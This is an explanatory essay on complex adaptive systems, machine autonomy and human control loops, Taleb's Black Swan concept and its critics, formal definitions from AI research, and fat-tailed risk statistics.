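# Black Swan Events in Complex Adaptive Systems and the Effect of Growing Autonomy

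## Complex adaptive systems, autonomy and human coordination

Power grids, financial markets and armed forces occasionally fail on a scale that nobody expected. The essayist Nassim Taleb calls events like these Black Swans, meaning that they lie outside an observer's expectations, have an extreme impact and look predictable only afterwards. It is unclear whether they become more likely as machines gain more freedom from human direction. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, has argued that autonomous weapons do make them more likely.

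The terms "complex", "autonomous" and "independent" each have an everyday sense and a technical one, and the argument changes depending on which one a writer means.

### What makes a system complex and adaptive

The computer scientist John Holland did much to establish the term "complex adaptive system". *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines these as systems with large numbers of components, or agents, that interact and adapt or learn. Examples include markets, ecosystems, the immune system and the Internet. An agent here is anything that receives signals and acts on them, such as a cell, a trader, a driver or a computer program.

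Holland lists four features that complex adaptive systems share. Agents send and receive signals in parallel. Their actions are conditional on the signals they receive, and an action may itself be a signal to other agents. Their rules form modules that they can recombine when they meet a new situation. Agents also change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance. This adaptation is slow and error-prone because rewards arrive late and carry little information about what earned them, as when a chess player wins a game without learning which moves were responsible.

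From the 1980s, a group of physicists, economists and biologists around the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico worked out a similar list. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe the consensus that complex adaptive systems have many components with nonlinear interactions (effects out of proportion to their causes), emergent behaviour, patterns at several scales of space and time, and behavioural rules that evolution and learning keep adjusting. They concede that this list is far from a formal characterisation. It does exclude systems that settle into a stable equilibrium, and Holland regarded such systems as essentially dead.

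Writers often use "emergence" as a synonym for surprise, so the term needs its own definition. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its individual parts lack, such as the wetness of water, which a single molecule does not have. Many authors also associate emergence with unpredictability, but McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary to it. Water, for example, freezes at a known temperature. Emergent behaviour in a system therefore does not prove that the system will produce unforeseeable disasters.

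### Road traffic as an example

Traffic jams are emergent in McKenzie's sense, and researchers have produced them under controlled conditions. For *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues marked out a ring 314 metres round in a Japanese baseball stadium, with no junctions, slopes or lane closures. Students drove identical cars around it and were told to drive safely in their own manner at a target speed of 30 km/h. The team varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 and tracked each with a laser scanner.

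With 25 cars, traffic ran smoothly, though small bunches formed and dissolved. On the second day of the experiment, jams appeared with 28 or more cars. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped vehicles travelled backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h while cars drove forwards into and out of it. An earlier outdoor experiment had produced similar results with 22 cars on a 230-metre ring. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* reported that some drivers there almost had to stop while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

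The mechanism is feedback. What a driver does changes what other drivers do, and their reactions affect that driver in turn. A driver who drifts too close to the car ahead eases off. On a fairly empty road, the gap reopens before the car behind has to respond. Engineers call this negative feedback, and it damps disturbances. On a crowded road, the car behind is too close to avoid responding. Its driver reacts a moment late and so brakes a little harder, and the next driver brakes harder still, until a car farther back comes to a halt. This is positive feedback, in which the reactions enlarge the disturbance.

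The change between free and jammed flow is a tipping point, a threshold at which a small change in conditions brings a large change in behaviour. Tadaki and colleagues place it between 25 and 28 cars on their ring, or roughly 80 to 90 cars per kilometre. Japanese expressways jam at about 25 cars per kilometre, which is consistent with this result because traffic there moves three times as fast and needs about three times the spacing. Near the threshold, with 28 to 30 cars, the ring carried both free and jammed flow, so an observer could not have predicted which would come next from the number of cars alone.

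The ring experiments show that a traffic jam can form without a bottleneck. They do not refute the view of some traffic engineers that every jam on a real road can be traced to a bottleneck if one looks far enough.

Emergence and tipping points can occur without adaptation. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) reproduces stop-and-go waves on a simulated ring with a standard mathematical model of driving, and the waves travel at about 15 km/h, as they do on the motorway north of Munich. But drivers who learn can shift the threshold at which jams form. On the first day in the stadium, with as many as 40 cars on the ring, average speeds fell as the ring filled, but the large swings in speed that mark a jam did not increase. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extreme caution among the drivers and left the main first-day sessions out of their analysis. Nobody had planned the comparison,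 so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates why adaptive systems are hard to forecast. A threshold measured last year may have shifted because the agents now behave differently.

### Complicated machines

A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex. *Engineering complex systems* (Ottino, 2004) uses the example of a Patek Philippe with about a thousand parts. A watchmaker can understand each part in isolation and put the whole back together. The watch does not adapt, and one key defect may stop it. Highways, the power grid and the Internet are complex, because engineers developed the components but nobody planned how they would all connect. Holland warns that the usual method of studying the parts and adding up their behaviour fails for systems like these, because the interactions need study as well.

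*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats the difference between complicated and complex systems as one of kind, not degree, and traces complexity to the nonlinear coupling of different actors who adapt to incentives. The number of parts therefore does not determine whether a system is complex, and the same machine can count as complicated on the test bench and become part of a complex system once it is in use. For example, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the predictions of house-price software can influence the prices people pay, and those prices then feed into the next predictions, a loop that testing the software alone would miss.

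### Autonomy and the forms of human control

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses and carries out actions without human direction. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the US research organisation CNA, distinguishes it from automation. An automated system follows a programme, whereas an autonomous one can "independently compose and select" among courses of action to reach a goal, and must cope with situations its designers did not anticipate. A washing machine is automated, for example, while a robot that finds its own way through a collapsed building is autonomous. Ilachinski also notes that experts share no single definition, and that scales from 0 (full human control) to 10 (full autonomy) have limited practical use because they ignore the machine's operating context.

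Military writers usually sort systems by the position of the human being relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a human **in the loop**, the machine does not act until a person decides. A remotely operated drone can work this way, with the operator making every decision about targets and force, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. A coding assistant can also work this way, with its changes taking effect only after a programmer approves them. The Pentagon now requires such approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

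With a human **on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. The standard military example is defence against missile salvos, which may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons allowed supervised systems to defend bases and crewed vehicles against such attacks, but not to select people as targets. The driving equivalent is a car that steers and brakes itself on the motorway while the driver watches, ready to take the wheel.

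With a human **out of the loop**, nobody supervises the action once the machine is running. Ilachinski found only one possible example among the weapons in use in 2017, the Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a radar and then attacks it. In civilian life, trading algorithms buy and sell without anyone approving or watching each trade. Helbing (2011) wrote in *FuturICT* that such programs already carried out most transactions in the world's financial system.

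The trading example also shows a weakness in the scheme. A trading firm can switch its algorithm off, so a person is on the loop over a day but out of the loop over a second. Anyone who calls a system "supervised" should therefore specify a time scale and give some reason to think the supervisor can understand what is happening and act within that time.

Official usage of "autonomous" is no more precise. Under the 2023 US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input after activation, even if an operator can override it. The term thus covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that these categories depend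 on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. A crude weapon can therefore be fully autonomous. The *Defense Primer* also notes that international forums have no agreed definition.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, revised US targeting doctrine states that humans currently initiate actions and describes future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

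### What human coordination consists of

Coordination is the work people do among themselves, and with their machines, to keep the parts of a system aligned, notice errors, and halt or redirect action. It differs from control, which describes the relation between a person and a machine. Coordination is easy to overlook because much of it is informal.

Suppose a lorry sheds its load just beyond a bend. The first drivers to see it switch on their hazard lights to warn people who cannot see the obstacle. Further back, a driver notices that traffic is oddly slow for the time of day and eases off the accelerator without knowing why. A police officer waves cars along the hard shoulder, where driving is normally illegal, or closes the road if the obstruction is bad enough. Sharing information, noticing anomalies, bending rules and stopping are different abilities, and a machine that takes over the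 driving may take over only some of them. Networked vehicles may well pass on a warning faster than hazard lights do, but it is harder to specify in advance how to recognise when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

Teams of people and machines need a further kind of coordination. Ilachinski expects the performance of autonomous systems to depend on how operator and machine interact as both adjust to changing circumstances. People have to translate their goals into instructions the machine can use, and they need to be able to find out why it chose one action over another. Without that explanation, an operator can still stop the machine but will have trouble knowing when to do so.

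The presence of people does not guarantee any of this. Every car in the stadium had an attentive human driver, and the jams still formed. The drivers responded mainly to the car in front, and nobody was directing the ring as a whole. The loss to a system when machines replace people depends on how much coordinating those people were doing.

### Two meanings of "independent"

When reporters write of drones that can "independently strike targets", as the Associated Press did in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, they mean that no human directs the strike. The word has a different meaning in statistics, where two failures are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

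A shared fault can make simultaneous failures in a fleet far more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 100 machines has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, which gives an average of one failure a day. If the failures are statistically independent, the chance that ten or more machines fail on the same day is about one in 13 million. If all 100 machines instead run the same software and fail only when a shared fault occurs, again with a daily probability of 1 per cent, the average is still one failure a day. But the entire fleet now fails on about one day in 100, and no machines fail on the other days.

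Most real fleets lie between these extremes. For n machines with failure probability p and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In the example, the standard deviation is about 1 when ρ is zero, 3.3 when ρ is 0.1 and 10 when ρ is 1. Even a modest correlation means that many more machines fail on a bad day, and testing the machines one at a time will not reveal the correlation.

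Machines in a fleet can therefore operate without human direction and still have correlated failures. One reason is identical software. Kolt and colleagues warn that safety failures may be correlated across products built on the same foundation model (a large AI model that many applications share), and that an attack that works against one such product may work against others. A machine can also fail because it reacts to a neighbour's error. Ilachinski counts fault tolerance among the advantages of robot swarms because the loss of one robot need not end the mission, but this advantage shrinks as failures become more correlated.

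Failures among human crews are not statistically independent either, because crews share training, orders and sometimes the same inaccurate map. Autonomy alone does not determine whether a fleet of machines fails together more often than the people it replaces, so this has to be established case by case.

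## What Taleb means by a Black Swan

Taleb's term "Black Swan" describes how an event relates to somebody's expectations. If a whole fleet of machines fails on the same day, the failure is a disaster for its operator, but it is a Black Swan only if the operator had no good reason to expect it. Much of the confusion about the term comes from treating it as a type of event, like a flood or a fire.

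### The three attributes

In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a Black Swan by three attributes. It is an outlier, outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past "can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it seem predictable.

The outlier condition depends on what experience had led people to expect, not on how often the event occurs in nature. The word "convincingly" matters because somebody has usually imagined almost any disaster, and a warning that nobody had reason to believe would not disqualify an event. In a later footnote in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the annotated version of the prologue, Taleb also counts the failure of a highly expected event to happen as a Black Swan.

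Taleb sets no threshold for extreme impact, and the impact can result partly from surprise. He argues that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, fewer would have lived on the exposed coasts and governments would have installed a warning system, so the same wave would have done much less damage.

The third attribute is a claim about psychology. Once people know how things turned out, they remember the few signs that pointed to the outcome and forget the many that pointed elsewhere. In *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, an opinion piece published during the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks, Taleb (2004) argued that this hindsight bias prevents people from learning properly from the past, and that they instead learn how to stop the last disaster. The prologue's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along the route of the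 previous German invasion and that Hitler's army went around.

Black Swans can also be beneficial. In scientific research and venture capital, an investor typically risks a limited stake and may gain many times that amount from a rare success. Surprise can be part of the benefit, because if everyone could see that a new kind of restaurant would make a fortune, a competitor would already have opened one.

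### The problem of induction and the turkey

The name comes from the story that Europeans had seen only white swans and assumed all swans were white until they found black ones in Australia. Philosophers use the story to illustrate the problem of induction, which is the difficulty of justifying a general conclusion from a limited number of observations. Seeing a million white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, but seeing one black swan disproves it. Taleb's technical book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) connects this asymmetry with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science progresses by ruling things out.

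Taleb uses capital letters to distinguish his subject from the logical problem of the black swan. In lower case, a black swan is an exception to a rule, and the logical question is whether such an exception is possible. The discovery of the actual bird surprised some ornithologists but had few other effects. A capitalized Black Swan is an exceptional event with large consequences, and Taleb is interested in the role such events play in history and how to live with them.

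Taleb thinks a small number of Black Swans explain almost everything in the modern world. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart dispute this in *The curse of the Black Swan* (2016). They object that Taleb never examines the claim systematically, and they describe the rise of democracy and capitalism and the improvement in human physical well-being as mostly gradual. Taleb's definition can be useful even if they are right about history.

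Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey. In the version he told the interviewer Charlie Rose, transcribed by My Money Blog, a butcher feeds a turkey for 1,000 days. Every meal confirms to the turkey, and to what Taleb jokingly calls its risk management department, that the butcher loves turkeys. The butcher kills it shortly before Thanksgiving.

A statistician who knew only the record of meals would have predicted no better than the turkey. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After one day, the turkey's chance of being alive and fed tomorrow is two in three. After 1,000 days it is 99.9 per cent, so confidence peaks just before the killing. The rule relies on each day being a draw from the same unchanging process, but the feeding was preparation for the slaughter. To foresee this, the turkey needed to know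 what a butcher does, which more days of the same data would not have revealed.

The butcher was not surprised, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* concludes from this that a Black Swan depends on the observer. A footnote in *On the Plumage of Birds* calls the search for an "objective Black Swan", the same for everybody, the most severe misreading of the idea. Anyone who calls an event a Black Swan therefore has to say for whom and at what date. An event can also stop being one simply because people learn more about it.

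### Low probability, high impact and other similar terms

Many writers use "black swan" for any low-probability, high-impact event. The Canadian disaster researcher Glenn McGillivray complained in The Conversation in 2020 that the label had spread to virtually all such events. *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, discussed below, also describes Black Swans in terms of their tiny probabilities.

This usage is looser than Taleb's, and it picks out different events. A given number will come up five times running on a European roulette wheel about once in 69 million attempts. A casino that has done the arithmetic and capped the stakes has foreseen this, so the run is a tail event but not a Black Swan. The turkey's death was a Black Swan for the turkey, even though it was close to certain for anyone who knew the butcher's plans. The economist John Kay makes a similar distinction in *Coronavirus*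 (2020), where he places Taleb's metaphor at the opposite pole from true randomness. Before the voyages to Australia, Europeans had not considered black swans at all, so they had not assigned them even a small probability.

**Grey swans** are extreme events that fit a known statistical pattern. Nobody can say when the next great earthquake will strike a fault, but seismologists expect one. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2022) summarises Taleb's view of such events as unpredictable but not unexpected. Whether an event is a grey swan also depends on the observer. Someone who assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve will be astonished by events that a fat-tailed distribution would have led them to expect.

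De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless try to measure blackness objectively. They take a list of past events of one kind, such as air crashes ranked by number of deaths, and fit a power law to it (a distribution in which very large events are rare but not negligible). From the fit, they estimate an upper cutoff, the largest size that the process can produce. The blackness β of a new event is then

β = (new event − previous record) / (estimated cutoff − previous record).

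An event smaller than the previous record has a negative β and is a white swan. An event that breaks the record but stays below the estimated cutoff has a β between 0 and 1 and is a grey swan. An event that exceeds the cutoff has a β above 1 and is a black swan.

Their clearest example is the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 in March 1974, which killed 346 people. The earlier record suggested a limit of about 200 deaths. But airlines had begun flying wide-body aircraft in the late 1960s, which carried roughly twice as many passengers as older models, so the true limit had jumped. By the same measure, September 11 and the First World War are black swans, but the stock market crash of 1987, which Taleb's prologue lists among its examples, is grey.

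The measure is reproducible, but it still depends on an observer, one who knows only the past death tolls. An engineer who had counted the seats on a wide-body aircraft could have foreseen a crash of that size. De Marzo and colleagues accept that studying a system's surroundings can sometimes reveal such jumps in advance. The method also works poorly with short records. So few pandemics are on record that, by their estimate, a new one would have to kill more than 5 billion people to count as a Black Swan.

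Donald Rumsfeld, the former US Secretary of Defense, popularized the term **unknown unknowns**. The engineering paper *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes known unknowns as things we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns as things we do not know we do not know. The date of the next great earthquake is a known unknown. An unknown unknown can be too trivial to be a Black Swan.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven also thinks that Black Swans include more than unknown unknowns. His paper *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) describes a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge or beliefs. This includes "unknown knowns", which other people know about but the observer does not, such as the turkey's death. It also includes events that the observer has thought of but dismissed because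 their probability seemed negligible.

**Perfect storms** are rare combinations of familiar events. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who studies engineering risk at Stanford, contrasts them with black swans in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012). She uses black swans to represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and perfect storms to represent aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. She makes the distinction because people have already observed the parts of a perfect storm and how they depend on one another, so an analyst can estimate the risk beforehand (Stanford press release, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk*, 2012).

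Dependences between events can greatly change how often they happen together. Suppose that in any year an earthquake has a 1 in 100 chance of cutting a power station's electricity supply, and a large wave has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding its backup generators. If the two are independent, both will happen in about one year in 10,000. If half of those earthquakes also cause such a wave, both will happen in about one year in 200. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence and multiplied the two probabilities would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50, and because of that error the resulting accident might look like a Black Swan.

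### September 11, Fukushima and COVID-19

Taleb treats the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a model case. His test is what people were doing the day before. He writes that if the authorities had thought the risk worth attention, airliners would have had locked bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack would not have taken place. The attack was a Black Swan for the victims but, as *On the Plumage of Birds* adds, certainly not for the perpetrators.

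The attack less clearly meets the condition that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it. Mueller and Stewart note that people had speculated for years about hijackers flying an airliner into a prominent building. In 1994, terrorists seized an airliner, and many believed they planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The 2001 attack was still a Black Swan for passengers and office workers, but it was closer to one of Aven's unknown knowns for officials who held some of the relevant information.

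Mueller and Stewart also question where the extreme impact came from. In 1985, a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about the same as the American loss in 2001. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, whereas the United States went to war. They conclude that the reaction to a shocking event largely determines whether it becomes a Black Swan, and that the reaction can be as hard to predict as the event.

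The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 fits the definition poorly because the historical record had pointed to its possibility. Earthquakes in 869 and 1611 had generated waves similar to those of 2011, and Paté-Cornell, as quoted in *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk*, faults the plant's designers for ignoring them.

*Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (2011) reports that proponents of nuclear power nonetheless applied the label to the core melts (accidents in which reactor fuel melts) at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, meaning that they were extremely unlikely. But even if a core melt was unlikely, it could hardly lie outside an engineer's expectations after Three Mile Island in 1979. The particular sequence of failures might still surprise people, and the theory of normal accidents addresses this kind of surprise.

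COVID-19 is the most disputed case, because Taleb himself rejected the label. "It was a white swan," he told Bloomberg in March 2020, adding that companies had no excuse for being unprepared (Mothership, *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event*, 2020). In *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Predictable* (2020), the economist Jeffrey Frankel kept the label but agreed that there had been warnings. He called the pandemic a known unknown because experts knew that something like it would probably come eventually, but could not say that it was likely in any given year.

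Taleb called the pandemic wholly predictable once it had arrived, and Vermeulen (2025), in *The black swan paradox*, suspects him of the hindsight that his own definition describes. This charge is weak because, as De Marzo and colleagues point out, several studies had warned of a new virus spreading, and so had Taleb himself in *The Black Swan*.

Vermeulen also asks whether "the event" means the outbreak or its worldwide consequences. A virologist could have expected a pandemic and still been surprised by how much of the world closed its schools and offices. Taleb's examples do not settle this question. In his prologue, he lists epidemics among the things that follow Black Swan dynamics, and he presents the 2004 tsunami as unexpected although people had known about tsunamis for centuries.

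If a Black Swan depended only on what the observer believed, COVID-19 would have been one for every company that had not thought about pandemics. Taleb says these companies had no excuse, but that judgment requires a standard for what they should have known. The only standard the prologue gives is the word "convincingly".

### Is the label vague, or an excuse?

Mueller and Stewart find it hard to tell what Taleb's definition includes. They are puzzled, for example, that he denies the 2008 financial crisis was a Black Swan. He compares it to a plane with an incompetent pilot, which is bound to crash eventually. Some people had called American house prices a bubble, but the timing of the crash and the extent of the damage came as a great surprise. Taleb could reply that a bank does not need to know the date of a crash to reduce its debts. The same argument would apply to tsunamis, however,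 so it would exclude some of his own examples.

They also object that the hindsight attribute is of little use for telling Black Swans from other events, because people, especially historians, find explanations for virtually everything that happens. This is correct, but Taleb can answer that the attribute has another purpose, which is to explain why people who have lived through one Black Swan remain unprepared for the next, since they believe they now understand what went wrong.

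A third complaint is selection bias. All of Taleb's Black Swans have an extreme impact because he defines them that way, which leaves out surprises that had little effect. Mueller and Stewart mention the bomb that killed 241 American troops in Lebanon in 1983, after which President Reagan withdrew the rest and won re-election easily. The complaint counts against using a list of Black Swans as evidence that surprises usually change history, but it does not damage the definition, since a category can be defined by its consequences.

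Risk researchers have tried to clarify the vocabulary. Aven's definition explicitly refers to the observer's knowledge and drops hindsight. Others would restrict the term to unknown unknowns because they think the wider meaning leads to poor risk management. Writers have also added "dragon-kings", extreme events that arise from their own mechanism and do not follow the pattern of smaller ones. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021), in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans and related concepts*, found that the relationship between these terms remained unclear despite considerable research.

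The criticism that the label excuses negligence matters more in practice. Paté-Cornell argues that industry and government have used "black swan" and "perfect storm" as reasons to wait for an accident before taking precautions. She considers true black swans extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of the few examples. Most new hazards, such as a new flu virus, give warning signs that organisations can monitor. Thekdi and Aven (2023), in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*, likewise observe that people often call major disasters unforeseeable when hindsight suggests many could have been foreseen.

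Taleb also objects to using the term as an excuse, as he showed by his irritation when people called COVID-19 a Black Swan. The label is a poor defence too, because whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. A company that calls its accident a Black Swan is saying that it did not expect the accident. An investigator can still ask who knew better and why the company had not consulted them.

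Taleb would disagree with Paté-Cornell about how far systematic analysis can go. She recommends working out how a system functions, listing the ways it could fail and estimating a probability for each, even where statistics are scarce. Taleb can reply that such a list contains only what somebody has thought of, and that her own example, AIDS, would not have been on it. He therefore advises making systems robust to forecasting errors.

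AIDS supports Taleb's view, while Fukushima supports Paté-Cornell's, because a routine search of the historical record would have revealed the danger. Nobody can know in advance which kind of case is more common, since hazards that no one has imagined can't be counted.

### Two formal definitions from AI research

Two recent papers on AI safety express the idea mathematically. Both use a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. In each state, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward (or a loss) and moves to another state with a certain probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it.

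Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, challenge the assumption that black swans come only from changing environments. They compare the real process with the same process as human beings perceive it. One function, u, distorts the size of rewards and losses, and another, w, distorts probabilities. Their "S-Black Swan", where the S refers to a stationary or unchanging environment, is a combination of state and action that meets two conditions:

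- Its true reward R is far worse than people perceive: R − u(R) < −C, where C is a large constant.
- Its true probability is above zero but below some small number ε, and people perceive it as zero.

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that loses 1,000 units, while those in charge believe the accident cannot happen and would lose only 200 units if it did. With C set at 500 and ε at 1 in 1,000, this is an S-Black Swan, because −1,000 − (−200) = −800, which is below −500.

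Lee and colleagues prove that such distortions do not change the best policy when there is only a single decision or only two states. With one decision, for instance, u keeps rewards in the same order, so the best option still looks best. Once there are three states and two steps, the best policy in the perceived world can differ from the best policy in the real one. They also prove that, as in the turkey example, more experience does not necessarily help. As the agent gathers data, its estimates converge on the perceived world, and under certain conditions the gap between the perceived and the real world stays above a fixed minimum.

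Lee and colleagues' empirical support is weaker. They cite the 2008 bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers and say that only investors' perception of the bank changed over the final 72 hours, but Taleb does not count the wider crisis as a Black Swan. Their example of distorted judgement is people who pay 15 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 10. These people give a rare loss too much weight, whereas an S-Black Swan requires people to give it no weight.

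As in Taleb's account, whether an event is a Black Swan under this definition depends on the observer, since a better-informed person would have different functions u and w. The definition drops Taleb's hindsight attribute and covers only harmful events. It also treats ignorance differently, because people in the model share the real world's list of states and actions, and a state they haven't imagined is on the list with a perceived probability of zero. Anyone applying the definition must know the true probabilities to check whether its conditions hold, which puts them in the butcher's position.

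Lee's result is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' claim that an unchanging power law produces only grey swans, though the two seem to conflict, because they assume different observers. De Marzo's statistician fits the right kind of distribution and is surprised only when the world changes. The people in Lee's model have the wrong picture of the world from the start.

The second definition comes from a paper on antifragility, Taleb's word for the capacity to improve under shocks. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, define a Black Swan through a "robustness gap":

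Δ(t) = V(π\*) − V(π†ₜ).

Here V is value in the real world, π\* is the truly best policy, and π†ₜ is the policy that looks best to the agent at time t. A Black Swan occurs when the gap between the real values of these two policies is large. Suppose the agent values its chosen policy at 100, but that policy is really worth 20 and the truly best policy is worth 90. The gap is then 70.

Because the gap depends on what the agent believes at time t, it can shrink as the agent learns. This preserves Taleb's point that an event may stop being a Black Swan once people understand it. Jin and Lee expect many Black Swans to become merely rare events in this way. In a footnote, they describe Black Swans as catastrophic events outside the system's current model, which is close to Taleb's meaning.

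The formula itself is further from Taleb's meaning because it compares averages, which don't show whether a loss was rare or sudden. A delivery company that uses a slightly inefficient route every day for years could build up a large gap without a single newsworthy event. Conversely, a one in 10 million chance of losing a million units changes the average by only 0.1, so a policy could have a tiny gap and still end in catastrophe.

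Jin and Lee also argue that Black Swans are inevitable in sufficiently complex AI systems. They rely on a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs under which the policy that looks best is catastrophically bad. The theorem shows that such beliefs are possible, but whether a particular system or its developers hold them is an empirical question.

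## Fat tails and why a good record can mislead

Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on what an observer expects. A fat tail is a property of the hazard itself, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total effect. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb insists the two ideas are separate but adds that fat tails make Black Swans worse. When tails are fat, a record can look excellent until one unexpected event, which can do more damage than everything before it combined.

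### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb sorts random quantities into two categories, which he calls Mediocristan and Extremistan. Quantities in Mediocristan have thin tails, so no single observation changes the total much. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) gives the example of adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people, which barely changes their combined weight. In Extremistan, tails are fat, and one observation can account for most of the total. If Bill Gates joined the same 1,000 people, he would own nearly all of the group's wealth.

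The two countries also differ in how an extreme total comes about. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, most likely both are about 2.05 metres tall. But if two people picked at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

The bell curve, the standard thin-tailed distribution, shows why. The probability of a result more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, so the probability of two in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The probability of a single result more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion, so two moderate surprises are over 1,800 times more likely than one huge surprise. Ruin in Mediocristan therefore usually takes a run of bad luck, which gives people time to react, while in Extremistan a single event can cause it.

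Taleb points out that fat tails usually make ordinary days calmer, rather than making large deviations more common as people often assume. Under a bell curve, 68 per cent of observations fall within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 75 to 95 per cent in financial markets. Long quiet periods are therefore normal in Extremistan and poor evidence of safety.

### The Pareto law

The simplest model of a fat tail is the Pareto law, which gives the probability that an event X is larger than some size x:

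P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the size of the smallest event and a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a, however large x is. In one of Taleb's examples, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the number of people by four, so a is 2. Under a bell curve, each doubling would divide the probability by a larger factor than the one before.

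The largest fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/a) of total harm if a is above 1. The table compares two values of a, with sizes given as multiples of the smallest event.

| | a = 3 | a = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average event | 1.5 | 7.25 |
| Smallest event in the top 1% | 4.6 | 53 |
| Average event in the top 1% | 7 | 384 |
| Share of total harm from the top 1% | 5% | 53% |

An exponent a of 1.16 gives the "80/20 rule", in which the largest 20 per cent of events produce 80 per cent of the total. A safety manager who ignored the worst 1 per cent of accidents would miss about a twentieth of the harm if a were 3, but more than half if a were 1.16. If a is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of the observations never settles on a fixed value.

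Large events under a Pareto law also have no typical size. Events above a threshold K average K × a/(a − 1), so the average grows in proportion to the threshold. Human life expectancy, by contrast, shrinks with age. A woman of 79 in a developed country can expect about ten more years, and a woman of 90 fewer than five.

Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, looked for this pattern in 43 economic variables, including share indices, currencies and commodities. He measured price moves in mean deviations, the average distance from the mean. Upward moves larger than 5 mean deviations averaged 6.5, those larger than 10 averaged 13.9, and those larger than 20 averaged 35.9, but only six moves were that large.

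A forecaster can therefore be right that a crisis is coming and still be ruined by its size. According to Taleb, the investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted a credit crisis but needed rescuing because it had not anticipated the extent of the damage. "Value at risk", a measure many banks use, has the same weakness. A bank may calculate correctly that it has a 99 per cent chance of losing no more than $1 million, but the calculation does not show whether it would lose $2 million or $100 million in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

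### Why averages settle slowly

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent observations approaches the true mean, if there is one. The speed depends on the distribution's tail. Taleb calculates how many observations other distributions need to match the accuracy of 30 observations from a bell curve. Several hundred are enough with a tail exponent of 1.5, but a tail like that of the 80/20 rule requires at least 100 billion.

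The reason is that rare events determine the mean, and most samples contain too few of them. With an exponent of 1.16, about 90 per cent of events are smaller than the mean. (Taleb uses a slightly lower exponent and gives 92 per cent.) If an agency has recorded 20 accidents of this kind, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them belongs to the top 1 per cent, which causes 53 per cent of the harm in the long run. The agency's average will then probably be far too low, even though its records are accurate.

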